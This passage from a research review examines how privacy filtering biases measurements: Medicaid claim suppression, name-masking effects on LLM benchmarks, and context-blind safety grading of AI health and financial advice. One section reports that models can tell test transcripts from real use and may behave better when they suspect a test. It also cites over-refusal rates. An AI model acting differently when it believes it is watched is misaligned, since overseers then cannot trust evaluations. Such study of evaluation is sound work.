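The last column is an approximate calculation from the published figures, not a finding reported by Rough and colleagues. It assumes that CMS removed 8% of inpatient claims in these years too, and that each diagnosis corresponds to one claim. For hepatitis C, 57% of the diagnoses would then have been in the removed 8% of claims and 43% in the other 92%. Dividing 57/8 by 43/92 gives about 15. This ratio is k in the bias formula, applied to how common a diagnosis is instead of how often a model fails. A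 filter that removes 8% of records can therefore more than halve a measured rate.

The published figures for HIV are not quite consistent. Bagley reports in *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression* that the recorded rate fell from 2,076 per 100,000 Medicaid beneficiaries in 2006 to 1,254 in 2007, a fall of 40% rather than 24%. The 24% figure may be what remained after the researchers allowed for an existing trend.

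Rough and colleagues compared different years rather than the same claims with and without the filter, so something else could have changed in 2007. This is unlikely because of the four unrelated conditions. If Medicaid had enrolled healthier people that year, or hospitals had begun recording fewer diagnoses, diabetes and stroke should have fallen too. The outpatient results are also consistent with the filter being the cause. It removed a much smaller share of outpatient claims, at least in Medicare, and the only statistically significant fall in outpatient diagnoses was 6.3%, for anxiety.

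### Why the bias spread

People who inject drugs can catch hepatitis C from shared needles, heavy drinking causes cirrhosis, and many people with an addiction are also depressed. Hospitals often list the addiction and the other condition on one claim, so when CMS removed a claim because of the addiction, it also removed the other diagnosis, which it was not trying to hide. A condition's recorded rate falls further the more often it shares a claim with addiction. Someone studying depression would have had little reason to suspect that a rule about drug treatment had removed more than a third of the inpatient diagnoses.

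The missing claims could also distort comparisons between hospitals. Rough and colleagues warned that a hospital that regularly admits people with addictions would show too few readmissions and so look better than it was. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a substance-use code, and 30% of them return within a month, compared with 14% of the others. The true readmission rate is 17.2%, but the rate in the research file is 14%. A second hospital has only 20 such patients per 1,000. If 30% of them and 15% of the others return, its true rate is 15.3% and its recorded rate is 15%, so the first hospital looks better even though its patients return more often.

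Removing claims can also make a single patient's history misleading. If a patient's first stay has no substance-use code and the second one does, only the second disappears, and the patient seems never to have come back. Researchers who compare treatments usually adjust for patients' other illnesses, but missing claims make some very sick people look fairly healthy. Frakt therefore expected the removal to damage studies of every kind of patient. Researchers at the Dartmouth Institute later found that it had led to drastic underestimates of spending and of how common diseases were, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years, Fueling Flawed Research*.

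A researcher who knew about the filter could have corrected some of these rates. If 24% of HIV diagnoses in the complete files were on claims that CMS would later remove, dividing the new rate by 0.76 restores the old level. This works only while the overlap between HIV and addiction stays the same, and the opioid epidemic was probably changing it. Rates of addiction itself could not be corrected this way, because no claims for it remained.

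### The case for withholding the claims

The confidentiality rules exist because addiction records can seriously harm the people in them. SAMHSA's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2017) lists the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child, discrimination by doctors and insurers, arrest and imprisonment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Protections for Individuals with Substance Use Disorders*, some people were avoiding treatment for fear of prosecution when the government developed the rules in the 1970s. The rules were meant to ensure that a treatment record did not make someone more vulnerable than a person who had not sought treatment. Frakt, who campaigned against the removal, called the caution "understandable" in a later article on The Incidental Economist.

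Weak privacy protections can also make the data worse. A person who avoids a clinic for fear of exposure generates no insurance claim, so a later policy change cannot add one to the data.

Bagley's main objection was that CMS had shared the claims for years without any apparent breach of confidentiality. SAMHSA could have let this continue while it amended the rules. That record is only modest evidence of safety when the outside data that someone could use to identify patients keeps growing, but it suggests that SAMHSA had time to look for a less drastic solution than removing the claims.

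### How researchers regained access

SAMHSA proposed new rules in February 2016 and published the final version in January 2017. Many of the researchers who commented on the proposal cited the JAMA letter, and SAMHSA agreed that excluding the claims was hampering vital public health research. Other commenters objected to wider access. One argued that most organizations holding such records could not check whether a research project was genuine or its protections adequate, and that only organizations with the resources to check should release data. SAMHSA rejected this restriction and relied on the reviews already required for research on people.

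Under the 2017 rules, insurers and other lawful holders of the records may share them for research without patients' consent, but are not required to. The researcher must document compliance with federal privacy or human-research rules, which generally means approval by an ethics or privacy board. The researcher is then also bound by the confidentiality rules, and must store the records securely, destroy the identifying details, and if necessary resist attempts to obtain the records through the courts. Publications may include only aggregate results that cannot identify anyone. Linking the records to another dataset requires approval from an ethics board. The organization that links them must delete the linked data afterward and may not give any of the data to law enforcement.

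The rules were due to take effect on February 17, 2017, but a White House review of new regulations delayed them until March 21, according to Psychiatric News' *Rule Governing Confidentiality of Substance Use Data Updated*. CMS stopped withholding the claims in mid-2017, but the gap affected research for longer. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Long-term Concurrent Use of Stimulants*, a 2018 study of people taking both stimulants and opioids, used Medicaid data that ended in 2010 because the researchers were still waiting for CMS to approve access to newer files.

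CMS still removes whole claims from data it supplies for other purposes. One example is BCDA, a service that sends claims to organizations coordinating patients' care. On April 23, 2026, it added 42 diagnosis codes to its suppression list. BCDA's *Additional Substance Abuse Diagnosis Codes Suppressed* (2026) warns that this will remove even annual wellness visits that list one of these codes as an additional diagnosis. CMS recommended leaving past claims unchanged, so anyone who uses the service to track a related condition may see a sudden drop in claims in April 2026 that doesn't reflect a change in patients' health.

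### From claims to conversations

Like a hospital claim, a conversation can cover several subjects, and dropping it because of one removes the others too. An evaluator who drops every conversation that mentions drug use should expect to lose some about depression, debt and prescriptions. But Rough and colleagues measured only how often a condition appears in the records, and medical claims can't show whether a model fails more often in the dropped conversations about depression than in the kept ones. CMS used a fixed list of codes, so an analyst could apply the list to an older, complete file and count the matching records. A developer that filters with an AI detector can make a similar count by subject, but only before deleting the conversations.

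## Experiments that replace names and places with placeholders

Masking is easier to study than dropping because the conversation stays in the sample. A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the real names and compare the answers. Most of these experiments measure accuracy and helpfulness rather than safety. Masking usually makes a model look slightly worse on these measures, and much worse when the task depends on the masked words.

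### Five ways to mask a sentence

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) compared five anonymization techniques in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. The table shows each one applied to an invented sentence.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna moved from London to Berlin, but her doctor is still in London. |
| Redaction | REDACTED moved from REDACTED to REDACTED, but her doctor is still in REDACTED. |
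| Generalization | PERSON moved from CITY to CITY, but her doctor is still in CITY. |
| Partial masking | An•• moved from Lo•••• to Be••••, but her doctor is still in Lo••••. |
| Random strings | Qm7x moved from Xj92Lp to T4vbKe, but her doctor is still in Xj92Lp. |
| Consistent substitutes | PERSON-1 moved from CITY-1 to CITY-2, but her doctor is still in CITY-1. |

In the original, Anna's doctor is in the city she left. Redaction and generalization lose this fact because both cities get the same marker. The other three techniques keep it and let software put the real names back into the model's answer. Partial masking leaves part of each name visible, which may help the model but also helps anyone trying to identify Anna.

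Consistent substitutes, also called pseudonyms, can carry more meaning than a numbered label. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship based largely on real conversations, replaces names with roles such as "the user's mother", which preserves the relationships. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) instead used an AI model to fill the gaps in redacted tutoring transcripts with realistic invented details. The researchers had no access to the original transcripts, so they could check whether a detail fitted the conversation but not whether it resembled what the student or tutor had written.

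### Eleven benchmarks with and without names

Deußer and colleagues gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once as written and once masked. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-27B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Teuken-7B from the OpenGPT-X project. The researchers left out coding and mathematics questions because these rarely contain personal data.

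In the main experiment, an AI detector looked for names, places, organizations, products and sums of money, and replaced each with a consistent label such as LOC-1. It also masked any worked examples in the prompt. After the model answered, software restored the original words so that the scoring program could compare the answer with the correct one.

The table shows how many points each model gained or lost on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures come from rounded scores, so they can be off by a point.

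| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | +2 | 0 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −4 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | −5 | −3 | −3 | −7 | −4 |
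| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | −8 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −10 |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 0 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | −48 | −22 | −35 | −24 | −44 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1 | +6 | +8 | +1 | +5 |
| WMT 2014 (English–German translation) | −3 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| Average | −6.8 | −2.3 | −5.2 | −4.3 | −6.9 |

Scores fell in 43 of the 55 combinations of model and benchmark, by five points or less in 34 of those 43. Most benchmarks had about 500 questions, so a change of a point or two for a single combination may be due to chance.

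RGB was the exception. It gives a model a question and a set of documents, some irrelevant, and tests whether the model can find and combine the right facts. Deußer and colleagues report drops of 0.22 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1. They attribute the drops to the model needing specific names to connect information from different documents. Part of the drop may also come from scoring, because software can restore a name only if the model copies its placeholder correctly.

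The number of masked words does not explain how far scores fell. RGB prompts contained 79 names or similar items on average and MuSR prompts 67, yet MuSR scores barely changed. Across all the benchmarks, the researchers found no statistically significant correlation between the size of the drop and either the number of masked items or the length of the prompt. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the error by counting placeholders.

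Masking also changed the ranking of the models on RGB. GPT-4o mini scored 0.80 on the original text and Gemma scored 0.63, but on the masked text GPT-4o mini scored 0.32 and Gemma scored 0.39. Someone choosing between them based on masked data would pick the model that does worse on real documents.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, four of the five models improved. Deußer and colleagues write that all five improved or held steady, but their table shows GPT-4o mini slipping from 0.61 to 0.60. They suggest that a name can trigger a false association from training and that masking the name prevents this. They did not test this explanation, and in one of their own examples, masking turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, a model answered the United Kingdom, but when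 a label replaced "Europe", it answered with a made-up placeholder for a country name.

### A solar eclipse without the Earth or the Sun

Some of the damage came from masking words that had nothing to do with privacy. One ARC question asks when a solar eclipse occurs. The detector treated the Earth and the Sun as locations and replaced them with LOC-1 and LOC-2, but it did not replace the Moon.

| Option | Original | Masked |
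|---|---|---|
| A | The Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun | The Moon blocks LOC-1 from LOC-2 |
| B | The first four planets line up | The first four planets line up |
| C | The Earth blocks the Moon from the Sun | LOC-1 blocks the Moon from LOC-2 |
| D | The Earth's shadow falls on the Sun | LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2 |

The model chose A, the correct answer, on the original question and D on the masked one. Deußer and colleagues say that the labels made both right and wrong options look partly plausible. But the masked question can still be solved. If LOC-1 is the Earth and LOC-2 the Sun, A is correct. If the labels are the other way round, A describes the Moon blocking the Sun from the Earth, which is also a solar eclipse, while D has the Sun casting a shadow. A stronger model might have worked this out, so the example shows a reasoning failure caused by masking.

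Another question did become impossible to answer once the detector replaced its two prices with labels. The original gave the price of a euro as $1.36 one day and $1.40 the next, and the model had to say what had happened. Given only the labels, the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

Detectors have the same trouble with numbers as with names in fiction. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a study in which AI models rewrite text to remove personal data, includes a pair of test sentences with the same twelve digits. The digits are a payment card number in one sentence and the number of pen strokes in an artwork in the other, but a cautious detector will mask them in both.

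In tests by Deußer and colleagues, the detector they used found over 91% of the items it was meant to find. Detectors can do much worse on harder material. *REDACT* (2026) covers 51 kinds of personal information in 25 languages, and the best system on a sample of 1,000 records, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of only 0.636 out of 1. Evaluators who use different detectors may therefore get different results from the same conversations.

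Masking can also raise a score by accident. In a MedQA question about an infertile man, the detector replaced three of the four answer options with product labels. The model had chosen a wrong option before masking, and afterward it leaned toward the only option still readable. Deußer and colleagues count this as a lucky correct answer, but they list a different option as correct, so the apparent gain may be a scoring mistake. In a physics question, the model picked the right option both times but got credit only in the masked version, because the scoring program rejected the format of its first answer.

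### Stronger models, better substitutes and a warning that did not help

Qwen and GPT-4o mini had the highest average scores on the original text and lost the most points when placeholders replaced names and places. Deußer and colleagues infer that stronger models make more use of specific names. A model trained on a lot of information about London can use it only if the text makes clear that the question is about London.

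But the stronger models also had more points to lose. Teuken scored 0 on ARC and 0.01 on HellaSwag before masking, so it could hardly fall on either. As a share of each model's original average, the losses were much closer: about 8% for Teuken, 9% for Llama and Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 11% for GPT-4o mini. RGB alone accounts for about half or more of every model's loss. With only five models, these results are weak evidence that masking will hurt today's much stronger systems more.

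The comparison of techniques used only GPT-4o mini, on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. On MuSR, the model scored 0.70 with consistent substitutes, 0.58 with generalization and 0.52 with redaction. The paper gives both 0.70 and 0.73 as the score on the original text. Random strings and partial masking did about as well as consistent substitutes or slightly worse, except that partial masking caused a large drop on RGB.

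Consistent substitutes probably did better for two reasons. First, if a story has three suspects and all of them are called REDACTED, the model can't keep track of who did what. Second, software can turn LOC-2 back into Berlin, but it can't recover the name behind REDACTED, so the scoring program may reject an answer even when the model found the right passage. The measured advantage of substitutes therefore overstates how much better the model understood the text.

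Deußer and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o mini that the prompt had been anonymized and that some context might be missing. Neither a short nor a long version of this warning significantly or consistently improved results on the same three benchmarks. The warning did not restore missing facts. It also did not explain the labels, for example that LOC-1 always meant the same place, so a more informative instruction might work better.

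### Comparing answers to masked and unmasked prompts

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike exam questions, have no fixed answer, so researchers can have an AI judge compare the answers to the masked and unmasked versions. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-Redactor*, a study of tools that protect prompts before they reach a company's servers. Their masking tool used consistent labels, as in the main experiment by Deußer and colleagues.

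| Prompts | Judge | Preferred answer to unmasked prompt | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with much personal data | Qwen 3.5 4B | 78% | 50 |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | Qwen 3.5 4B | 80% | 50 |
| Text with much personal data | Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 20 |

Qwen 3.5 4B wrote all the answers, so in the first two rows it judged its own answers. The third row uses a different judge to check for bias, but covers only 20 prompts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, compared with about 65% to 87% in the first row. The researchers generated the prompts from a few dozen templates with invented details, so the results may not carry over to real requests. Both models are small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger model might handle the labels better.

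Agyemang and colleagues call the loss in answer quality modest, but their percentages don't measure its size. A judge could prefer one answer 78% of the time whether the other was useless or nearly as good. They also don't report whether they restored the original details before judging. If they didn't, the judge may have disliked the placeholders rather than the advice.

In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) tested ways to anonymize real ChatGPT prompts containing personal data. An AI judge compared answers to the original and anonymized prompts, and the researchers turned its verdicts into a usefulness score from 0 to 100. An ordinary detector removed about 75% of the personal details and scored 70. A method in which one copy of GPT-5 tried to identify the person and another rewrote the text in response removed 94% but scored 46. Qwen3-30B, which rewrote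 the prompts using instructions the researchers had tuned for this task, removed 98% and scored 79. Careful rewriting can be better than simple masking for both privacy and usefulness.

The same study rewrote MedQA questions to disguise their writing style, which is a more drastic change than replacing names. When Qwen3-30B rewrote the questions, accuracy on them ranged from 29% to 59%, depending on the instructions the model received. The tuned instructions, which told it to keep every fact needed for the diagnosis, disguised the style far better than the method based on identification attempts. Accuracy was also higher, at 46% compared with 29%.

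### The cost to a user and the error in an evaluation

If a hospital masks every prompt before sending it to a chatbot, a lower score on masked text measures a real loss, because its staff will get worse answers. If users send unmasked prompts and only the evaluator masks them, the lower score is a measurement error. GPT-4o mini, for example, scores 0.32 on RGB with names masked and 0.80 with names left in. On similar documents, 0.32 would be a fair forecast of its performance for the hospital but a severe underestimate for users who send unmasked prompts.

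As with dropping, the error in an overall score depends on how many conversations are affected and by how much. For masking, it is the share of conversations altered multiplied by the average change in their scores. If masking alters a fifth of conversations and lowers their success rate by five points, the overall rate falls by one point. An error of that size hardly matters for a helpfulness score of 80%, but it would be ten times as large as a failure rate of 0.1%.

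The benchmark averages understate the effect of masking on the questions it changes. ARC questions contained 0.61 different names on average, so at least 39% of them had nothing to mask. Qwen's four-point loss on ARC must have come almost entirely from the other questions, which made up at most 61% of the total, so the loss on those was at least 6.6 points.

The direction of the error can change when an evaluator grades the answers that users originally received. The model saw the real text when it wrote them, so masking can't have made them worse, but the grader sees only the masked version. Suppose a model gives a distressed user the wrong number for a crisis line. If the masking tool turns the number into PHONE-1, the grader can't see the mistake, and the measured failure rate will be too low. A correct number would also become PHONE-1, so a strict grader might mark a good answer as unhelpful.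 Deußer, Agyemang, Loiseau and their colleagues all had models write new answers to the masked prompts, so their results don't measure this kind of error.

### Refusals, unsafe answers and recognizing a test

The evidence on how placeholders affect safety behavior is mostly indirect. Refusals can depend heavily on how a request is worded. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models refusing requests they should have answered, found that Llama3-8B refused 55% of the time on a task about offensive language when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Stricter prompts generally reduced refusals across models, but they made almost no difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The study used older models and changed instructions rather than names, so it makes it plausible that placeholders affect refusals but doesn't show how much or in which direction.

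Masking could easily make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a user asks whether two named medicines are safe together, and the detector replaces both names with product placeholders. A model that would have given dangerous advice about those medicines now has to ask which ones the user means, and a grader will rightly call that safe. Masking can also make a model look less safe than it is if a placeholder hides a reason for caution, such as an age showing that the user is a child. Masking names also prevents evaluators from checking whether a model treats people differently because of their names.

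Placeholders might also make a conversation look artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Surface features affected their judgments. Their verdicts on real conversations depended partly on which AI had written the replies, mainly because of that AI's style.

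A more realistic setting can make a model less likely to suspect a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a closer imitation of a coding assistant's working environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from this environment with those from a standard testing tool and judged the new ones less test-like 74% of the time. Neither experiment was designed to measure placeholders, but both suggest that visible signs of editing could matter.

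OpenAI's data give a rough upper limit on the effect of masking in ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from real conversations before GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of them as tests. The rate was 5.1% where the model had written a new final answer, but those conversations had gone through the same removal, so comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of masking. Even if the removal had caused every one of those labels, it would have affected only about 5% of conversations. The effect could still be large in the conversations that lost the most text, if these made up a small part of the sample.

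Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new answers to conversations from its own production traffic and compared their failure rates with those of its original answers. The model saw the full text when it wrote the original answers but a masked version when it wrote the new ones, so the difference in failure rates includes any effect of masking. It also includes the effects of different software and tools, which the researchers consider the main source of their largest errors. To isolate the effect of masking, they would have to run the same model with the same tools on both versions of each conversation.

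## Financial and health advice judged with and without the user's circumstances

Whether advice is safe often depends on who it is for, and removing personal details from a conversation can hide this from the grader. A weight-loss plan that suits most adults can be dangerous for a teenager recovering from anorexia, and a grader who doesn't know about the anorexia has no reason to object.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the user's circumstances matter by having an AI model grade the same answers twice. The grader saw only the question and answer in context-blind grading, and also saw a profile of the person asking in context-aware grading.

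### The same answers, graded twice

The researchers started with 2,700 Reddit posts on four financial and four health subjects, including debt, home buying, dieting and drinking. AI models picked out the posts that asked for advice, sorted them by subject and wrote twelve questions for each subject. Two researchers then chose six of the twelve, for 48 in all. The questions contain no personal details.

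To create the profiles, the researchers recruited online workers with postgraduate degrees who said they had professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These workers invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Vulnerability covered debt and low income, isolation, illness and poor access to resources. Highly vulnerable clients had several of these problems. Each profile listed 14 facts, such as age, savings, health and family situation. The researchers kept three profiles at each level for finance and three for health.

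GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. The grader, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer for the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the quality of the answer's safeguards. It then followed written rules to turn these ratings into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

| Advice | Model | Blind score | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
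|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for every model in both fields. For low-vulnerability clients, the blind score was close to the context-aware score in health and about 0.7 points too low in finance. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, reports the same results.

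The blind score can therefore match the average context-aware score even when it is wrong for almost every user. If 28% of the people asking GPT-5 for financial advice were highly vulnerable and the rest had low vulnerability, the context-aware scores would average about 5.04, the same as the blind score. The blind and context-aware failure rates are less likely to match. If a score of 3 or less counts as a failure, lowering a vulnerable client's score from 5 to 3 adds a failure that raising secure clients' scores from 5 to 6 can't offset.

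### Adding facts to the question

Users often reveal some of their circumstances, so in a second experiment Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts either by how relevant to safe advice professionals thought they were, or by how likely chatbot users said they would be to mention them. The table shows what a low-vulnerability client adds to a question about whether to pay off debt or invest.

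| Facts | What the user reveals |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| One | A stable income of $185,000 a year |
| Three | Also a $350,000 mortgage on a $500,000 home, a $45,000 car loan, no credit card or student debt, and $85,000 in savings |
| Five | Also a spouse, a second income, two children and excellent health |

With no facts, a model has to give advice that covers every kind of debtor. With this income, the client can probably afford to do both, but may still have expensive credit card debt. The next two facts rule out that debt, so investing while paying the mortgage on schedule is probably reasonable. The last two barely change the advice. A general answer posed little danger to this household, and GPT-5's financial advice for such clients scored an average of 5.76 even with no facts in the question.

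Suppose the same question comes from another of the invented clients, a single father who earns $18,000 a year from gig work, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards. He should almost certainly pay off the cards before investing anything. A general answer that treats the two options as a matter of preference could cost him money he can't spare, and a blind grader couldn't tell him from the first client.

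For highly vulnerable clients, disclosing five facts raised the context-aware score from about 3 to almost 4. In finance, the gap between blind and context-aware scores shrank from 1.74–1.88 points to 0.71–0.89, depending on the model. In health, it shrank from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude and from 2.14 to 1.32 for Gemini. Disclosure did not close the gap, but it removed half or more of it in finance and over a third in health, so Kempermann and colleagues understate the impact when they describe it as minimal.

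The blind grader could also read the facts in the question, so part of the narrowing may come from stricter blind grading rather than better answers. The order of the facts made no significant difference, probably because the two lists shared most of their top five facts, on average 4.5 in health and 3.75 in finance.

Models may also make poor use of what users tell them. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of AI investment advice, found that models based their recommendations mainly on one fact about the client and largely ignored the rest. Adding a fourth or fifth fact would then do little to make the advice safer.

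In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) had five models answer 30 requests for advice from each of ten invented users, with and without facts about the user. GPT-5.2 graded the answers and had those facts in both cases.

| Model | Harmful advice, without facts | Harmful advice, with facts | Fabricated information, without facts | Fabricated information, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
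| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 13.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.3% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 17.0% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Giving models facts about the user made harmful advice less common in every model, but the models also began to make things up. Each percentage is based on 300 answers, so Claude's improvement was a drop from 14 harmful answers to 6. The experiment suggests that a model will give worse advice when responding to a conversation stripped of the user's circumstances than it would give the real user.

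### Whether a vulnerable profile lowers any score

The two-point drop in *Safe for Whom?* has at least two possible explanations. The grader given the user's circumstances may have identified real dangers that the blind grader missed, or it may mark down almost any answer when the user is described as poor, ill or alone. The profiles were hypothetical, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the grader against expert judgments.

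The grader's instructions make the second explanation more plausible. Only the context-aware version allowed the grader to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. This rule alone could account for up to half of the drop for highly vulnerable users and all of the rise for users with low vulnerability. The context-aware version also changed the scale for safeguards, giving only 4 out of 7 to general safeguards that ignored the user's particular vulnerabilities. The models were never given the user profiles, so they could hardly have scored higher except by luck.

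Two cases from the paper illustrate both explanations. In each, the answer scored 5 without the profile and 2 or 3 with it. A 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym. The answer mentioned disordered eating only in its last line. It recommended that she eat less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist. These habits could trigger a relapse, so the low score seems right.

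In the other case, the single father with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggested putting the money in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues object that his cards charge over 20% interest, while savings earn about 4%. At those rates, leaving $3,500 in savings would cost him about $560 a year, or $47 a month. But the answer's next step was to pay off high-interest debt. The researchers also worried that terms such as "CD ladders" would overwhelm him. That criticism is fair, but a score of 2 or 3 looks harsh.

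A few tests could separate the explanations. Researchers could remove the rule about adding or subtracting a point and see how much of the gap remains. They could pair a question with a profile whose problems are unrelated to it, such as a question about mortgages from a wealthy person recovering from anorexia. If the score still fell by two points, the grader would be lowering scores for vulnerability itself. They could also have professionals write a careful answer for each vulnerable client, which a sound grader should score highly. Doctors and financial advisers could also grade a sample of answers with and without the profiles.

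Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, ran a control of this kind on a different task. They had 13 AI graders classify 194 prompts containing recent slang or references to recent events as safe or unsafe. The graders' instructions included an explanation of the unfamiliar term, an explanation taken from another prompt, or no explanation. The right explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while the wrong one caused no notable drop, so AI graders don't react to just any added text. But the definition of a slang word gives a grader much less reason for caution than a description of someone in debt and poor health does.

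AI graders can also be too lenient when they have a user's profile. According to Alloula and colleagues, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that common safety graders such as Llama Guard missed many dangers when judging safety for a particular user.

Checks of AI graders against human judgment are still limited. For *Fund2Persona* (2026), five finance professionals and ten people with investment or fund experience compared pairs of personalized financial answers. They preferred the same answer as the AI graders 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is encouraging, but it only measures agreement about which answer is better, and a grader could rank two answers correctly while scoring both two points too low.

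### The same comparison on real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used real conversations instead of hypothetical profiles. Its data came from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded these conversations on a seven-point scale adapted from *Safe for Whom?*. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

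For context-aware grading, GPT-5-mini extracted lasting facts relevant to health from each user's earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, habits, money problems and family situation. This produced profiles for 5,657 of the conversations, and the grader then scored those conversations again.

| Country | Conversations | High-risk, blind | High-risk, context-aware | Low-risk when blind but high-risk with the profile |
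|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |
| All | 5,657 | 29.3% | 44.9% | 25.8% |

The last column is a share of the conversations that the blind grader rated low-risk. About one in four of these became high-risk once the grader knew more about the user. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises to a user who wanted to tone their muscles. The score fell from 6 to 1 when the grader learned that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because lifting heavy weights could cause a hernia.

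The context-aware instructions again allowed the grader to add or subtract a point. To test whether this explained the result, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the three underlying ratings, whose scales were identical in both versions. With the profile, the grader rated harm as more likely and more severe, and safeguards as weaker. Changes in these ratings accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the change in overall scores, so the one-point adjustment was probably not the main cause. But all three ratings would also change if reading about someone's illnesses made the grader harsher on any advice. The instructions encouraged such harshness by focusing mostly on the user's risks, barriers and constraints, and hardly at all on their strengths.

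The pattern across subjects is better evidence that the grader was responding to specific dangers. The blind grader rated conversations about fitness and lifestyle fairly safe, but when the grader had users' profiles, the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. The share rose much less for questions about symptoms and existing conditions. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the blind score, so it can't simply be because these questions had less room to get worse. It also makes medical sense, since someone asking about a disease usually mentions it, while someone asking for a workout plan may not mention an old operation.

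Random variation in grading could also explain some of the changes. Between 34% and 41% of conversations scored lower with the profile, and 11.5% to 14.3% scored higher. Even if all the increases and an equal number of the decreases were random, about two-thirds of the decreases would remain unexplained. Grading the conversations a second time without the profile would give a better estimate of the random variation.

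The context-aware scores had no clinical check. One author read 128 conversations that the blind grader had rated high-risk and found a concrete problem in each, but this is weak evidence about those that became high-risk only with the profile. Some of the context-aware failures, though still risks to the user, may not be ChatGPT's fault, because the model may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered.

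The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what dropping conversations would do. Without profiles, the grader rated about 22% of all 15,555 health conversations high-risk, but 29.3% of the 5,657 from users who had already revealed lasting facts relevant to their health. An evaluator who dropped those 5,657 would report the rate for the remaining 9,898, which must have been about 18%. The dropped conversations were rated high-risk about 1.6 times as often as the kept ones. A real filter would act on the content of each conversation rather than on the user's history, so its ratio could be quite different.

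### What sanitizing might hide

None of these researchers removed personal details from a real conversation and then graded it again, so the idea that sanitizing blinds graders in the same way is a plausible inference. Suppose a user writes that she is 17, has just finished treatment for anorexia and wants to lose weight before a school dance. If a filter removes her age and medical history, the grader sees an ordinary question about dieting. An answer that recommends counting calories will probably pass, even though the user had told the model about her anorexia.

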